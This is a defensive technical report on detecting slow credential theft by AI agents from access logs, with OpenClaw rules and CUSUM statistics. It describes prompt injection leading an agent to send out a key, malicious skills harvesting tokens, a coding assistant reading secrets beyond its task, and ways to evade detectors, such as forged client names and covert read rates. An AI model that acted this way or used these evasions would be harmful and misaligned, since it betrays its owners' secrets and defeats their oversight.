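# Detecting slow credential theft by autonomous agents from access patterns

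## Credentials, agents and slow theft

A credential is a secret that grants access to a system, such as a password. Software more often uses API keys (strings that a program sends with each request to an online service), OAuth tokens (which let one service act for a user at another) and SSH keys (which are used to log in to remote machines). A service admits anyone who presents a valid credential. NIST, the US standards institute, has warned that a fixed API key or a long-lived token does not prove who is presenting it, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

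An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and changes its surroundings through its tools. A tool that reaches a company's database or mail needs a credential, so a useful agent holds or can reach several credentials.

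Slow exfiltration is theft spread over days or months so that the amount accessed in each period stays close to normal. If an agent usually reads thirty keys a day and reads thirty-one today, the extra read does not stand out, and a defender who judges each access by itself will allow them all. Detecting the theft requires some knowledge of what the agent normally does.

### How an agent comes by a credential

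Credentials are usually stored in credential profiles, which combine a secret with details of the account or service it opens. For example, a profile might contain a database's address, a user name and the password. A profile is high-value if it gives access to production systems, money or other credentials. The file, vault or service that holds the profiles is the credential store. Stores range from a text file in a project folder to managed services such as Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, which *Cloud forensics* (Dreymann, Azed and P., 2025) describes from the viewpoint of Microsoft's incident responders.

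The sequence is much the same in either case. A user or a project's instructions tell the agent where the credential is. The agent runs a tool that reads the file, or that calls the vault under a non-human identity (an account belonging to software). The tool returns the secret as output, and the agent puts it into a request to the service it is trying to use. Unless the tool hides the secret, the output also goes into the text that the language model processes. That model often runs on another company's servers, so a careless read can accidentally send the secret outside the organization.

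### Three kinds of thief

The first thief is an agent controlled by text it has read. For example, an agent summarising a web page may find an instruction there to fetch the deployment key and post it somewhere, and may comply. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces this attack, called prompt injection, to a failure to separate instructions from data. The resulting read of the credential store comes from the right identity on the right machine. The hostile text appears only in the agent's transcript, the record of what the agent read and which tools it called.

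A person who takes over an agent's computer leaves much the same trace at the store. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports a case from the security company Elastic in which commands issued through the ChatGPT desktop application read an internal infrastructure document and then the user's password store. Elastic's Mike Nichols said such an agent's activity "looks exactly like the employee who installed it".

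An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that needed one GitLab access token to review software changes. The file with the token also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an external AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant pulled all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs inherit, often including secrets) and exposed more secrets. "Theft" is a loose term for this, since nobody was trying to steal, but the passwords did leave the company. A plain text file keeps no access log of its own. The account comes from the security company NordLayer, whose AI Scout tool observed the session.

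The third thief is an outsider who gets hold of an agent's key and uses it elsewhere. The research organisation METR lost a key this way in 2026, and the outsider used it for about three weeks. After such a theft, the agent's transcript contains no further evidence because the agent is no longer involved. The evidence is in the logs of whichever service the key opens, often as requests from an unfamiliar network address. But the address can also look legitimate. Google described an attacker who worked from inside a victim's cloud, and Biometric Update notes that the requests therefore came from legitimate addresses.

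| Thief | Log of the credential store | Agent's transcript | Log of the service that the credential opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacked by text | A read by the usual identity from the usual machine | Hostile text, followed by the read | Use by the agent, or by an outsider who has received the key |
| Agent exceeding its task | The same kind of read; nothing if the store is an unaudited file | An ordinary task, followed by an excessive read | Often nothing |
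| Outsider with an agent's key | New reads only if the key opens the store itself | Nothing after the theft | Use under the agent's identity, often from a new address |

### One access event

An access event is one logged read or use of a credential. Google Cloud's *Collect Microsoft Azure Key Vault logging logs* includes a sample entry for the reading of one secret. Cut down to the fields that matter here, with the sample's placeholder names and numbers, it looks like this:

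```
TimeGenerated=2025-01-07T20:00:00Z  OperationName=SecretGet
Resource=EXAMPLE-VAULT  requestUri_s=.../secrets/example-secret/...
identity_claim_idtyp_s=app  identity_claim_appid_g=00000000-0000-...
CallerIPAddress=127.0.0.1
clientInfo_s=azsdk-net-Security.KeyVault.Secrets/4.3.0
httpStatusCode_d=200
```

The time is in UTC. SecretGet retrieves a secret's value, while SecretList returns only names. The request address contains the secret's name, so an investigator can tell a test password from the emergency administrator account. The two identity fields show that the caller was an application and which one. The caller's network address and client software come next. The code 200 means that the read succeeded.

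Some of these fields are less trustworthy than others. Microsoft explains that the client itself supplies the client information string, so a thief can write anything there. The entry also omits details an investigator would want, such as which process on the machine made the call, what task the agent was on, and where the secret went next.

The most important gap is that a secret store's log normally records when a secret is read, but not when it is used or sent out. AWS lists every kind of entry that its store, Secrets Manager, writes to the CloudTrail log. The list includes retrievals, changes, rotations, copies to other regions and deletions, but nothing about what a caller does with a secret afterwards. If the secret is a database password, the database may log its use. Sending the secret out may appear in network logs, or in no log at all. Stores do log some kinds of use. A store's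 log shows when somebody uses a key that opens the store itself, and Azure's vault logs each signature it makes with a cryptographic key it holds.

Following a credential from theft to use takes two logs, one of each event. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports both for AWS keys planted on decoy machines. The keys were honeytokens, credentials with no legitimate use, so any access to them was suspicious. Over six days, one thief's machines took 53 of them. The decoys logged each theft, and a separate alert fired when anyone tried a key at AWS, which happened within ten seconds of each theft. In the last run, the attempt came from a machine that had never touched a decoy, so the two logs had to be matched by key rather than by network address. The thief also sent between 43 and 473 forged client names per run, which makes that field weak evidence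 of who is making a request.

All this requires a log. Dreymann and colleagues point out that administrators must enable logging separately for each Azure vault, and that without it investigators struggle to tell which secrets an intruder read.

### A rule, a novelty and a count

Suppose the application in the sample entry is a coding agent that has read secrets from this vault every working day for months, but never example-secret. Should the entry raise an alert?

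Under a fixed rule, somebody decides in advance which accesses raise an alert, without reference to the agent's history. For example, every read of example-secret might raise one. Dreymann and colleagues suggest alerts of this sort for certain secrets, and they suit emergency accounts, which hardly anyone uses. Such a rule works from its first day, but it would be useless for a secret that twenty programs read every hour.

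A fixed rule can also be based on the number of secrets retrieved. Elastic's *AWS Secrets Manager Rapid Secrets Retrieval* (2024), written for Amazon's store, fires when one identity retrieves 20 or more different secrets within a short time. Applied to the Azure example, it would not fire on a single read, or on an agent that took one new secret a day for a year.

A novelty signal is an alert on a combination that has not occurred before. This application and this secret have never appeared together, so a signal based on that pair would fire. Elastic's *First Time Seen AWS Secret Value Accessed in Secrets Manager* (2020) alerts the first time an identity programmatically retrieves a secret value, so, as described, it would not fire for an agent that has been reading secrets for months. A signal based on the pair is stricter, but it would also produce a false positive whenever a developer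 gives the agent a legitimate new job.

A volume signal measures how far an agent's number of reads for the day is from its baseline, the description of its normal access learned from past logs. One extra read is well within the usual variation. The signal can still catch a slow thief, but only after the surplus has persisted for some time.

Both Elastic rules also exclude any request whose client name is that of a common web browser, presumably to spare analysts the alerts from people clicking around in the console. A thief can therefore evade both rules by forging a browser's client name.

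### Where the baseline comes from

The idea of comparing activity with a learned baseline goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She reasoned that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally, so a record of normal use can expose a break-in even if nobody knows which weakness the intruder exploited.

Denning's system uses audit records with six parts: subject, action, object, exception condition, resource usage and time stamp. The Key Vault entry fits this format almost unchanged, with the application as subject, SecretGet as action and example-secret as object. The system keeps statistical profiles of how subjects normally behave towards objects. It matches each new record to the right profile, updates the profile and reports an anomaly if the behaviour differs too much from the norm.

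One of her tests for "too far" uses the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of past values. A new value is abnormal if it falls outside *m* ± *d* × *s*, where the defender picks *d*. By Chebyshev's inequality, a value from an unchanged source falls outside that range with a probability of at most 1/*d*², whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4 the bound is 1/16, which is a weak guarantee. A company that checks 1,000 identities once a day could average up to about 62 false positives daily. Real counts usually produce fewer than the bound allows, but a defender has to confirm that with data.

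A profile that adapts to legitimate changes in an agent's work will also adapt to a thief who gradually steals more, until the theft becomes part of the baseline.

### Has an agent done this?

A limited search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no documented case of an AI agent deliberately and slowly taking credentials from one store, but this does not prove that no such case exists.

The NordLayer case is the closest to slow theft in pace, with 10 sessions over three weeks, but it was an accident. A campaign run on ARTEX, an open-source framework for attack-testing with agents, is the closest in intent. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes agents that took API keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and used them to pay for more searching. Moses, writing for Amazon, gives October 3 to November 5, 2026 as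 the period in which Amazon's decoys captured the agents' requests, which may not match when the thefts began or ended. The agents' records named hundreds of targets, not all of them necessarily breached. The campaign was long, but it consisted of many separate thefts, with no sign that an agent stayed in one store and took a little each day.

Most other cases are fast. In the attack Google confirmed, the attacker used agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours, though a person had written the prompt and the instructions, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites an FBI alert about intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours. Symantec captured the instructions of an agent built to perform up to 100,000 malicious actions, including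 credential theft, without human approval. But the honeypot never executed the attacker's tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, so the instructions are evidence only of a plan.

Thieves may have no reason to wait. In 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware, Elastic found that attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after infection, and a stolen key may not work a month later. Or slow theft may happen without anyone noticing. Amazon and Symantec both made their discoveries with decoys on the open internet, which attract agents that scan widely but would miss one that reads only a single company's vault. The public record can't settle which explanation is right, though the first seems enough to account for most of what it contains.

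Research offers little help so far. Chu surveyed 116 papers, ending the search in April 2026, and found no benchmark that tests for attacks that build up across sessions. The survey's category for these attacks includes only those that write something into the agent's memory, so it would exclude an agent that reads one extra key a day and writes nothing.

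## Signals from the credential store of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that its owner talks to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can run shell commands, read files and send messages. Its central program, the Gateway, runs all the time, passes incoming messages to one or more agents and connects the agents to their tools. The Gateway needs many credentials and keeps most of them in one folder, `~/.openclaw`. Access to these credentials is harder to monitor than access to an Azure vault, because programs read them straight from the disk and no service logs the reads.

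### Where the credentials are

The layout changed during 2026. In February, Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, an analysis that the Cloud Security Alliance published, described OAuth tokens, API keys and pairing credentials in unencrypted JSON text files. The project has since moved many of them into SQLite, a database that lives in an ordinary file. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* and OpenClaw's *Database layout* give these locations, most of them inside `~/.openclaw`:

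| Credential | Location | Form | Normal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, Discord and Slack tokens | `openclaw.json` or environment variables | Text | Gateway |
| WhatsApp login | `credentials/whatsapp/<account>/creds.json` | JSON | Gateway |
| List of approved senders | `credentials/<channel>-allowFrom.json` | JSON | Gateway |
| Keys and tokens of client devices | `client/credentials.sqlite` | SQLite | Desktop app or command-line client |
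| Model auth profiles | `agents/<agent>/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite` | SQLite | Gateway, through a child |
| OAuth tokens for tool servers | `state/openclaw.sqlite` | SQLite | Gateway |
| Model auth profiles, old location | `agents/<agent>/agent/auth-profiles.json` | JSON | `openclaw doctor`, during an upgrade |

A model auth profile holds the agent's credentials for its language model provider. OpenClaw admits new senders through pairing, in which an unknown sender receives a short code that the owner approves within an hour, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. The list of approved senders contains no secret, but anyone on it can give the agent orders, so writes to the list matter more than reads.

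OpenClaw's documents are inconsistent about where pairing data is stored. The storage map still lists the JSON files, while *Database-First State Refactor* assigns pairing to the shared database. A defender can find out which applies on their own machine by approving a sender and checking whether the files or the database changes.

According to OpenClaw's *Database schemas*, the Gateway owns the databases and fetches model credentials through an isolated child process that keeps its database connection open between requests. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* (2026) says that the Gateway loads the secrets its configuration refers to into memory when it activates that configuration, not at each request. Reads of the configuration file should cluster around startup.

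SQLite does not encrypt its files by default. OpenClaw recommends full-disk encryption and file permissions that limit access to the owner's account. Neither stops a program running under that account from reading the files, and the agent's shell commands normally run under it unless the owner has turned on the sandbox.

### What OpenClaw logs and what needs auditing

OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes an audit ledger kept by the Gateway. By default, the ledger records when each agent run and tool call starts and finishes, along with the agent, the run, the outcome and the tool's name. It never stores the tool's arguments, file names, web addresses or results. If an agent uses a shell tool to print `openclaw.json`, the ledger will show the use of the shell tool but not that the agent printed the file. This ledger does not match Huang's statement in February that OpenClaw logs all tool calls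 with full parameters.

The operating system can supply the missing file name. On Linux, one line in the rules of the audit system is enough to watch a file:

```
-w /home/claw/.openclaw/openclaw.json -p r -k claw-secret
```

Each time a program opens the file for reading, Linux then logs the time, the path, the program, its process number, its parent's process number and the user. It doesn't log the reads that follow, so the Gateway's child may open a SQLite database once, read credentials from it all week and leave only one log entry. The file with the model profiles also contains the agent's sessions, transcripts and memory indexes, so a program may open it without reading any credentials. Opening the file was much stronger evidence of credential access when the profiles had a file of their own. OpenClaw also supports PostgreSQL, a database server, for which a defender would need the server's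 own query log.

| Event | OpenClaw's own records | Operating-system auditing |
|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a tool | Yes: agent, run, time, tool name | The command line, if the tool starts a program |
| A program opens a credential file | No | Yes: program, user, time, path |
| The Gateway reads one profile in a database | No | No, only the opening of the file |
| A paired device starts a run | Only with an optional setting | No |
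| Somebody starts a run with a shared token | The run, but not the person | No |
| A thief uses a stolen token at an outside service | No | No |

The ledger also keeps rows for only 30 days, and at most 100,000 of them. An agent that makes 2,000 tool calls a day fills it in 25 days, since each call adds one row when it starts and another when it finishes. Anyone looking for a theft that lasts months has to copy the rows elsewhere. The Gateway drops records when its queue is full or it crashes, and OpenClaw warns that the absence of a row proves nothing. According to OpenClaw's *Audit records*, the command `openclaw agent exec` deletes its temporary folder, including the audit evidence, when it ends.

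The ledger is also vulnerable because it shares a database with the OAuth tokens for tool servers, so a thief who can write to that file could take the tokens and delete the evidence. Huang raises the general problem of local logs without integrity protection and suggests sending them to another machine.

### Unusual frequency

Huang lists the lack of any runtime detection of abnormal behaviour as a gap in OpenClaw. A defender therefore has to write the rules, and a count of file openings is a simple place to start:

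```
once a day, for each program p and credential file f:
    n    = times p opened f today
    m, s = mean and standard deviation of n over the last 30 days
    if n > m + 4 * max(s, 1):  alert
```

This rule is Denning's test with *d* = 4 and a minimum of 1 for the standard deviation. Without the minimum, a file that the Gateway opens exactly once a day would have a standard deviation of zero, and a second opening on the same day would raise an alert. The rule needs the time, path and program of each opening from the operating system's audit log.

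An alert on repeated reads of `openclaw.json` would catch a malicious skill (a downloadable extension for the agent) that reopens the file every few minutes to collect new tokens as the owner adds them. It would also fire when the owner restarts the Gateway a dozen times during an afternoon of troubleshooting.

Access frequency is a weaker signal for `openclaw.json` than for a vault. A thief has to request secrets from a vault one at a time, but can copy every token in `openclaw.json` by opening it once. The thief can then send or use the tokens slowly without opening the file again. Counting how often the file is opened still helps against a thief who returns for fresh tokens, but if that adds only one or two openings a day, the count has to run for a long time to detect them.

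### Reads of a high-value profile

For some profiles, a single read should trigger an alert. A defender can identify them by checking what each profile gives access to, whether that access is read-only or allows changes, whether the profile leads to other credentials, and how quickly the owner could revoke it.

The token that controls the Gateway ranks highest among OpenClaw's credentials, because its holder can direct the agent and, through it, reach most of the others. OAuth tokens for mail or source code come next, because a thief can use a mailbox to reset passwords and a code repository to pass malicious changes to other people. OpenClaw's *Per-person and companion storage* puts personal GitHub credentials for command-line use in their own directory, which makes them easy to watch. A WhatsApp login lets a thief message the owner's contacts as the owner. Theft of a model API key mostly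 costs the owner money, so a key with a low spending limit is a minor profile, as is the token of a bot in a test channel.

A file with several profiles has the same rank as its most valuable profile. Since `openclaw.json` can contain both the Gateway token and a test bot's token, an alert on that file cannot distinguish between them. Moving the valuable secret to a separate file or an outside vault solves this.

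Value alone does not justify an alert on every read. Let *r* be the number of legitimate reads of a profile in a quarter, *q* the chance that a thief reads it once in that quarter, and *L* the loss if that happens. If every read raises an alert, the share of alerts that are thefts is roughly *q*/(*q* + *r*), and the expected loss behind each alert is *qL*/(*q* + *r*). Suppose that *q* is 1 in 100, that a high-value profile would cost $100,000 and that a minor one would cost $500:

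| Expected loss behind one alert | One legitimate read a quarter | 40 legitimate reads a day |
|---|---|---|
| High-value profile | $990 | $0.28 |
| Minor profile | $5 | $0.0014 |

If an analyst's look at an alert costs $20, only the rare read of the high-value profile is worth it. A frequent read of a minor profile is hundreds of thousands of times less urgent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern survives large changes to them. For a high-value profile in constant use, the answer is a narrower rule that ignores most legitimate reads, such as one that fires only on a new program. For the rare one, the rule can be blunt:

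```
on each opening of credential file f:
    if value(f) = high and f has fewer than 1 normal opening a week:  alert
```

The path comes from the audit log, and the defender supplies the table of values. The rule would catch a hijacked agent that opens the GitHub directory in a month when nobody is publishing code. It would also fire when the owner publishes a new release or when a monthly backup copies the directory.

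### A new token or paired device

A thief who gets a device of their own approved can use the agent without stealing any file. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), the project's draft threat model, includes an attacker who intercepts a pairing code before it expires. The useful log field here is the device behind each run. OpenClaw records it only if the owner turns on `logging.audit.executionIdentity`, which is off by default. The record replaces the device's identifier with a keyed code, but a defender can still recognise a code that has not appeared before:

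```
on each run:
    d = device code in the run's identity record
    if d first appeared less than 7 days ago
       and the run starts a shell or file tool:  alert
```

OpenClaw deletes identity records after 30 days, so the defender must store the list of known codes elsewhere. Otherwise a tablet that its owner uses every six weeks would look new each time. A legitimate new phone will certainly trigger the rule. A short message asking the owner whether they have just paired one should be enough to distinguish it from a theft, provided that the message goes to a device the thief doesn't control.

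Theft of a shared token or password is harder to detect. OpenClaw leaves runs that use one unattributed, because a secret that several people can hold does not identify any of them. If an owner always connects through an authenticated profile, the first unattributed run is a novelty signal. However, OpenClaw also leaves commands typed on the Gateway's own machine unattributed, so the owner's first local command would trigger the same signal. Rules about new devices do not catch a thief who writes from the owner's chat account, and a thief who steals a bot token from the configuration file can use it at Telegram without the Gateway detecting it.

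### A new process

The combination of program and file is probably the best signal that OpenClaw's store offers, because so few programs have a reason to open these files:

```
on each opening of credential file f:
    who = (program, command line, user)
    if who has not opened f in the last 90 days:  alert
```

The audit log records the program, user and path, and can also record the command line. The rule needs all three parts of `who`. The Gateway runs on Node.js, a general program for running JavaScript, so the program field may be `node` for both the Gateway and a malicious script. The parent process doesn't reliably distinguish legitimate from malicious access either, because the helper that legitimately reads model credentials is a child of the Gateway, and a shell that the agent starts usually is too.

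Attackers have already attempted this kind of theft on a large scale. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that researchers found 341 malicious skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, and that the number later passed 800, about a fifth of the registry. Auth0, which sells identity services, says the campaign mainly targeted a plain text file of credentials. A skill that starts a script to read such a file would trigger the rule the first time it ran.

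Old files allow a stricter version. According to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, running code no longer uses the old JSON files as active state. If `auth-profiles.json` is still on the disk, hardly anything should open it:

```
on each opening of auth-profiles.json:
    if the program is not openclaw doctor:  alert
```

An owner could leave a dummy file there as a honeytoken. The general rule would fire on the repair tool, `openclaw doctor`, which OpenClaw also runs during updates. The tool imports each old file, records a migration receipt and then removes the file, so an analyst can dismiss the alert by finding a receipt with the same time. New backup software, a virus scanner or a text editor would also trigger the rule, but none of them leaves a receipt.

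Plugins are the main gap in these signals. According to the project's security guide, they run inside the Gateway's process, so when a malicious plugin opens a credential file, the access appears under the same program, command line and user as the Gateway's.

### An unusual time or order

Time of day is useful for people, who mostly work regular hours. It is less useful for OpenClaw, which can run scheduled jobs at any hour. A rule can still learn each program's habits:

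```
on each opening of f by program p:
    if p opened f on at least 30 of the last 60 days
       and never within 2 hours of this time of day:  alert
```

The first condition prevents alerts on files with too little history. The rule needs only the time, program and path. It would catch a hijacked agent that reads the configuration at 4 a.m. with a program the owner uses every afternoon. It would also fire when the owner travels to another time zone or schedules a new nightly job.

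Order is more promising, and it goes some way towards closing the gap that plugins leave. If the Gateway reads its configuration at startup and on reload, then a later opening by the same process is out of place:

```
on each opening of openclaw.json by the Gateway itself:
    if the Gateway did not start or reload in the last 60 seconds:  alert
```

This rule compares the audit log with the Gateway's start and reload messages. It could catch a plugin that waits a day before looking for tokens, but a settings change through the Gateway's control page might also trigger it. A defender should watch a clean installation for a week or two before relying on the rule, because the description of loading at activation dates from February and the storage code has changed a lot since.

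Another order is typical of an agent hijacked by a web page:

```
within one run, in this order:
    the agent starts web_fetch
    a child of the Gateway opens a credential file
    the agent starts web_fetch or a message tool
    -> alert
```

In a theft, the agent reads a hostile page, opens the file containing the secret and sends the secret out. OpenClaw's ledger records the first and last steps as tool calls, and the audit log records the file opening. A legitimate run produces the same sequence if the agent looks up an error message, checks the owner's configuration and fetches another page of documentation. The ledger contains no file names and the audit log contains no run number, so the defender must match their entries by time. The match may be wrong if several agents are working at once.

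### After the secret has been read

All five signals depend on a file being opened or a run starting. Once the Gateway has loaded a token into memory, it can use the token repeatedly without another access event. Code in the same process, including a plugin, may be able to take the token from memory. A program that inherits environment variables can also read any tokens in them without opening a file.

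Once a secret enters the agent's context, the text that the language model processes, the agent can put it in a message, pass it to another agent or write it to a new file. Like a vault's access log, the store's log shows none of this, even if the agent sends the secret out a few characters at a time.

OpenClaw removes secrets from its logs and transcripts, and no setting turns this off. The owner can add patterns for other kinds of secret, but a pattern filter may miss a secret that the agent has encoded or split. The transcripts can still contain pasted secrets and file contents, which makes them a second credential store. OpenClaw 2.0 moved the transcripts into SQLite too, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

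OpenClaw also supports secret references, which let the configuration point to a secret stored elsewhere. According to OpenClaw, these references do not isolate one process from another. If a readable copy of the secret remains on disk, the agent can open it with a file or shell tool and bypass the redaction. References reduce the number of copies a defender has to watch only once the owner has removed the old ones.

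### What the threat analyses say about credentials

OpenClaw's threat model, dated 4 February 2026, divides credential access into two threats. In token theft, malware or someone with access to the device reads tokens from configuration files. The threat model lists only file permissions as protection and rates the remaining risk as high because the tokens were in plain text. Credential harvesting is the same theft by a malicious skill. The threat model lists no protection specific to skills, and because skills run with the agent's privileges, it rates the remaining risk as critical and gives the threat top priority.

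The model's recommendations include encrypting stored tokens, replacing them regularly, confining skills to a sandbox and isolating credentials from skills. Moving the credentials to SQLite does not encrypt them, and a program running under the owner's account can still open the file. None of the ten recommendations in the model's summary is to monitor who reads the credentials.

Huang also rates plain-text credentials as critical. He is more optimistic about skills, because OpenClaw has a scanner that checks their code line by line for dangerous patterns, such as reading environment variables alongside network access. According to the project's model, the marketplace's own checks looked only at names, descriptions and file paths, and simple disguises would defeat them. These are different checks, so both accounts can be right. Of the three, only Huang calls for a baseline of the agent's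 behaviour with alerts on sudden changes, but he rates its absence as only a medium risk. That rating seems too low for slow theft, because a thief who is already inside has passed the preventive controls.

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, examined four cases from January and February. In one, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. The researcher read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, then gave the agent instructions through its chat page and gained full control of the container it ran in. This is why access to the Gateway ranks above access to anything it protects. In another case, a demonstration, a poisoned skill passed 4,000 downloads within an hour, though its makers had exploited weaknesses in the marketplace to make it look trustworthy.

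MITRE lists two techniques for credential access: harvesting through the agent's tools and reading the agent's configuration. Its countermeasures for these are all limits on permissions. Its table lists logging only as a defence against attacks that plant false content in the agent's memory. Okta, an identity company that got OpenClaw to disclose an OAuth token in a test, also advises companies to limit what agents can reach and to avoid long-lived tokens, according to IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*.

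## How long it takes to find two extra reads a day

Suppose a vault holds 400 credential profiles and logs every read. OpenClaw's store does not log every read. Agents read each profile once every ten days on average, which makes 40 reads a day. A thief who controls one of the agents adds two reads a day. Detecting the theft from the number of reads can take anywhere from a few days to forever, depending on how the defender counts them.

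The example assumes that reads occur independently at a steady average rate, so the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a mean of 40 reads a day gives a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 reads. About 70% of normal days have between 34 and 46 reads. The thief's reads also follow a Poisson distribution and add an average of two a day, which raises the mean to 42 during the theft, well inside that range.

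### A limit on each day's total

The simplest volume signal is an alert whenever a day's total reads exceed a limit. Suppose the defender accepts at most one false positive in 1,000 days. The probability that a normal day has 61 or more reads is 0.00120, which is slightly too high, while the probability of 62 or more is 0.00076. The defender therefore sets the limit at 61 and gets an alert at 62 or more reads, with a false positive about once in 1,320 days.

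While the thief is active, the probability of 62 or more reads in a day is 0.00228, so the first alert takes 438 days on average. By then the thief has made about 876 reads, enough to go through the whole store twice. If the thief makes exactly two reads every day instead of averaging two, the first alert takes 532 days on average. An alert is also weak evidence of theft, because it is only three times as likely on a day with theft as on a day without.

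Commercial and open-source detectors use more refined statistics than a fixed limit, but many still look for a sudden change. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) ran OpenSearch's anomaly detector on login activity in a small testbed. It caught 3 of 20 borderline scenarios, in which the suspicious behaviour was not obvious.

### Adding up the days

A running sum does better because the thief's reads accumulate faster than the noise. Let *λ* be the normal number of reads a day and *δ* the number that the thief adds. After *T* days the surplus is *δT*, while the standard deviation of the normal total has grown only to √(*λT*). If the defender alerts when the total is *z* standard deviations above its expected value, the chance of catching the thief reaches one half when

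*δT* = *z*√(*λT*), or *T* = *z*²*λ*/*δ*².

A *z* of 3.09 gives a single test a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive. With *λ* = 40 and *δ* = 2, *T* is 9.55 × 40/4, or about 95 days. A defender who wants a 90% chance of detecting the extra reads has to add 1.28 to *z*, which doubles the time to 191 days.

Since *δ* is squared, halving the theft quadruples the time:

| Thief's reads a day | Days until even odds | Reads taken by then |
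|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 95 |
| 2 | 95 | 191 |
| 1 | 382 | 382 |
| 0.5 | 1,528 | 764 |

The last column is worrying because a slower thief, though it waits longer for each credential, steals more of them before it is likely to be caught.

Astronomers face the same problem when they look for a faint source against background radiation, so their results can be used to check the formula. Vianello (2017), in *Significance of an excess in a counting experiment*, used simulations to find how many extra counts a source needs for detection at five standard deviations. If the curve he fitted holds at counts this large, the example would take 258 days to reach a 50% chance of detection, compared with 250 days by the formula.

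There is also a limit that no test of the total can overcome. In *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019) proved that if someone inserts extra data packets into a Poisson stream while an observer watches the timing, the number that can stay hidden grows with √(*λT*). Applied to reads instead of packets, their bound allows a thief about 17 reads in a year if the observer is to do little better than guess, meaning that the probabilities of a false positive and a miss add up to at least 0.9. Seventeen credentials may be all that a thief wants. The bound covers only the number and timing of reads, though, and a defender can also look at which profile the agent read and from where.

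### CUSUM

The 95-day figure assumes that the defender starts adding on the day the theft starts, but the defender doesn't know which day that is. Starting too early adds noise from normal days to the sum. E. S. Page's 1954 paper *Continuous Inspection Schemes* introduced CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a running sum that uses the data to set its starting point.

CUSUM needs the normal rate *λ* and a guess at the rate during theft, *μλ*. Here *μ* is 42/40, or 1.05. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, give the update rule for Poisson counts. If *S* is the sum so far and *x* is today's count, then

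new *S* = max(0, *S* + *x* ln *μ* − *λ*(*μ* − 1)).

The added part is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable today's count is under theft, divided by how probable it is without theft. It is positive when the count points to theft and negative when it doesn't. Dividing everything by ln *μ*, which is 0.0488, turns the sum into reads and makes the rule easy to follow:

```
S = 0
each day:
    x = number of reads today
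    S = max(0, S + x - 41)
    if S >= 82:  alert
```

The defender subtracts 41, roughly halfway between the normal 40 and the 42 during theft, so *S* drifts down by about one a day in normal times and up by about one a day during a theft. Whenever it would fall below zero, it starts again from zero. Five days might look like this:

| Day | Reads | Reads minus 41 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | +3 | 3 |
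| 2 | 39 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 36 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 47 | +6 | 6 |
| 5 | 43 | +2 | 8 |

On day 3 the sum would have been −4, so it is reset to 0. Without the reset, a quiet spring could leave the sum so far below zero that a thief could make many extra reads in the summer before it reached the alarm threshold.

The textbook detection delay is about ln(*γ*)/KL, where *γ* is the average number of days between false positives and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence for theft that one day of theft supplies. For Poisson rates of 40 and 42 reads a day, KL is 42 × ln(42/40) − 2, or 0.049. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the output of language models, explains that an alert requires ln(*γ*) units of evidence and each observation contributes KL units on average. With *γ* = 1,000 days, the delay is about 6.9/0.049, or 140 days.

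For a thief this slow, 140 days is too pessimistic. The formula holds for a fixed change as *γ* becomes very large, and a change of 5% is too small for it at *γ* = 1,000. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proved that an older pair of approximations becomes exact as the change shrinks, provided that the sum barely overshoots its threshold. With *h* as the threshold in units of evidence, they are:

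- days between false positives = (e^*h* − *h* − 1)/KL₀
- days until detection = (e^−*h* + *h* − 1)/KL

KL₀ is the same divergence with the two rates swapped, here 0.048. Setting the first expression to 1,000 gives *h* ≈ 3.98, which corresponds to the 82 reads in the rule above. The second expression then gives 61 days. *S* usually jumps a few reads past its threshold, so in practice a threshold nearer 75 would come closer to 1,000 days, with about the same delay. The 61 days is the average delay for a theft that begins when *S* is zero, which is the worst case for the defender.

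CUSUM takes 61 days, compared with 438 for the daily limit, but has a slightly higher rate of false positives. Comparing those 61 days with the 95-day sum is unfair because the sum produces far fewer false positives. A defender who ran one 95-day test after another would see one only about every 260 years. With false positives that rare, CUSUM would need about 151 days. According to Ramtin and colleagues, no other method has a shorter worst-case delay for the same *γ* when the defender knows both rates.

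Raising the threshold by another 20 reads would nearly triple the time between false positives and add only about 20 days to the detection delay.

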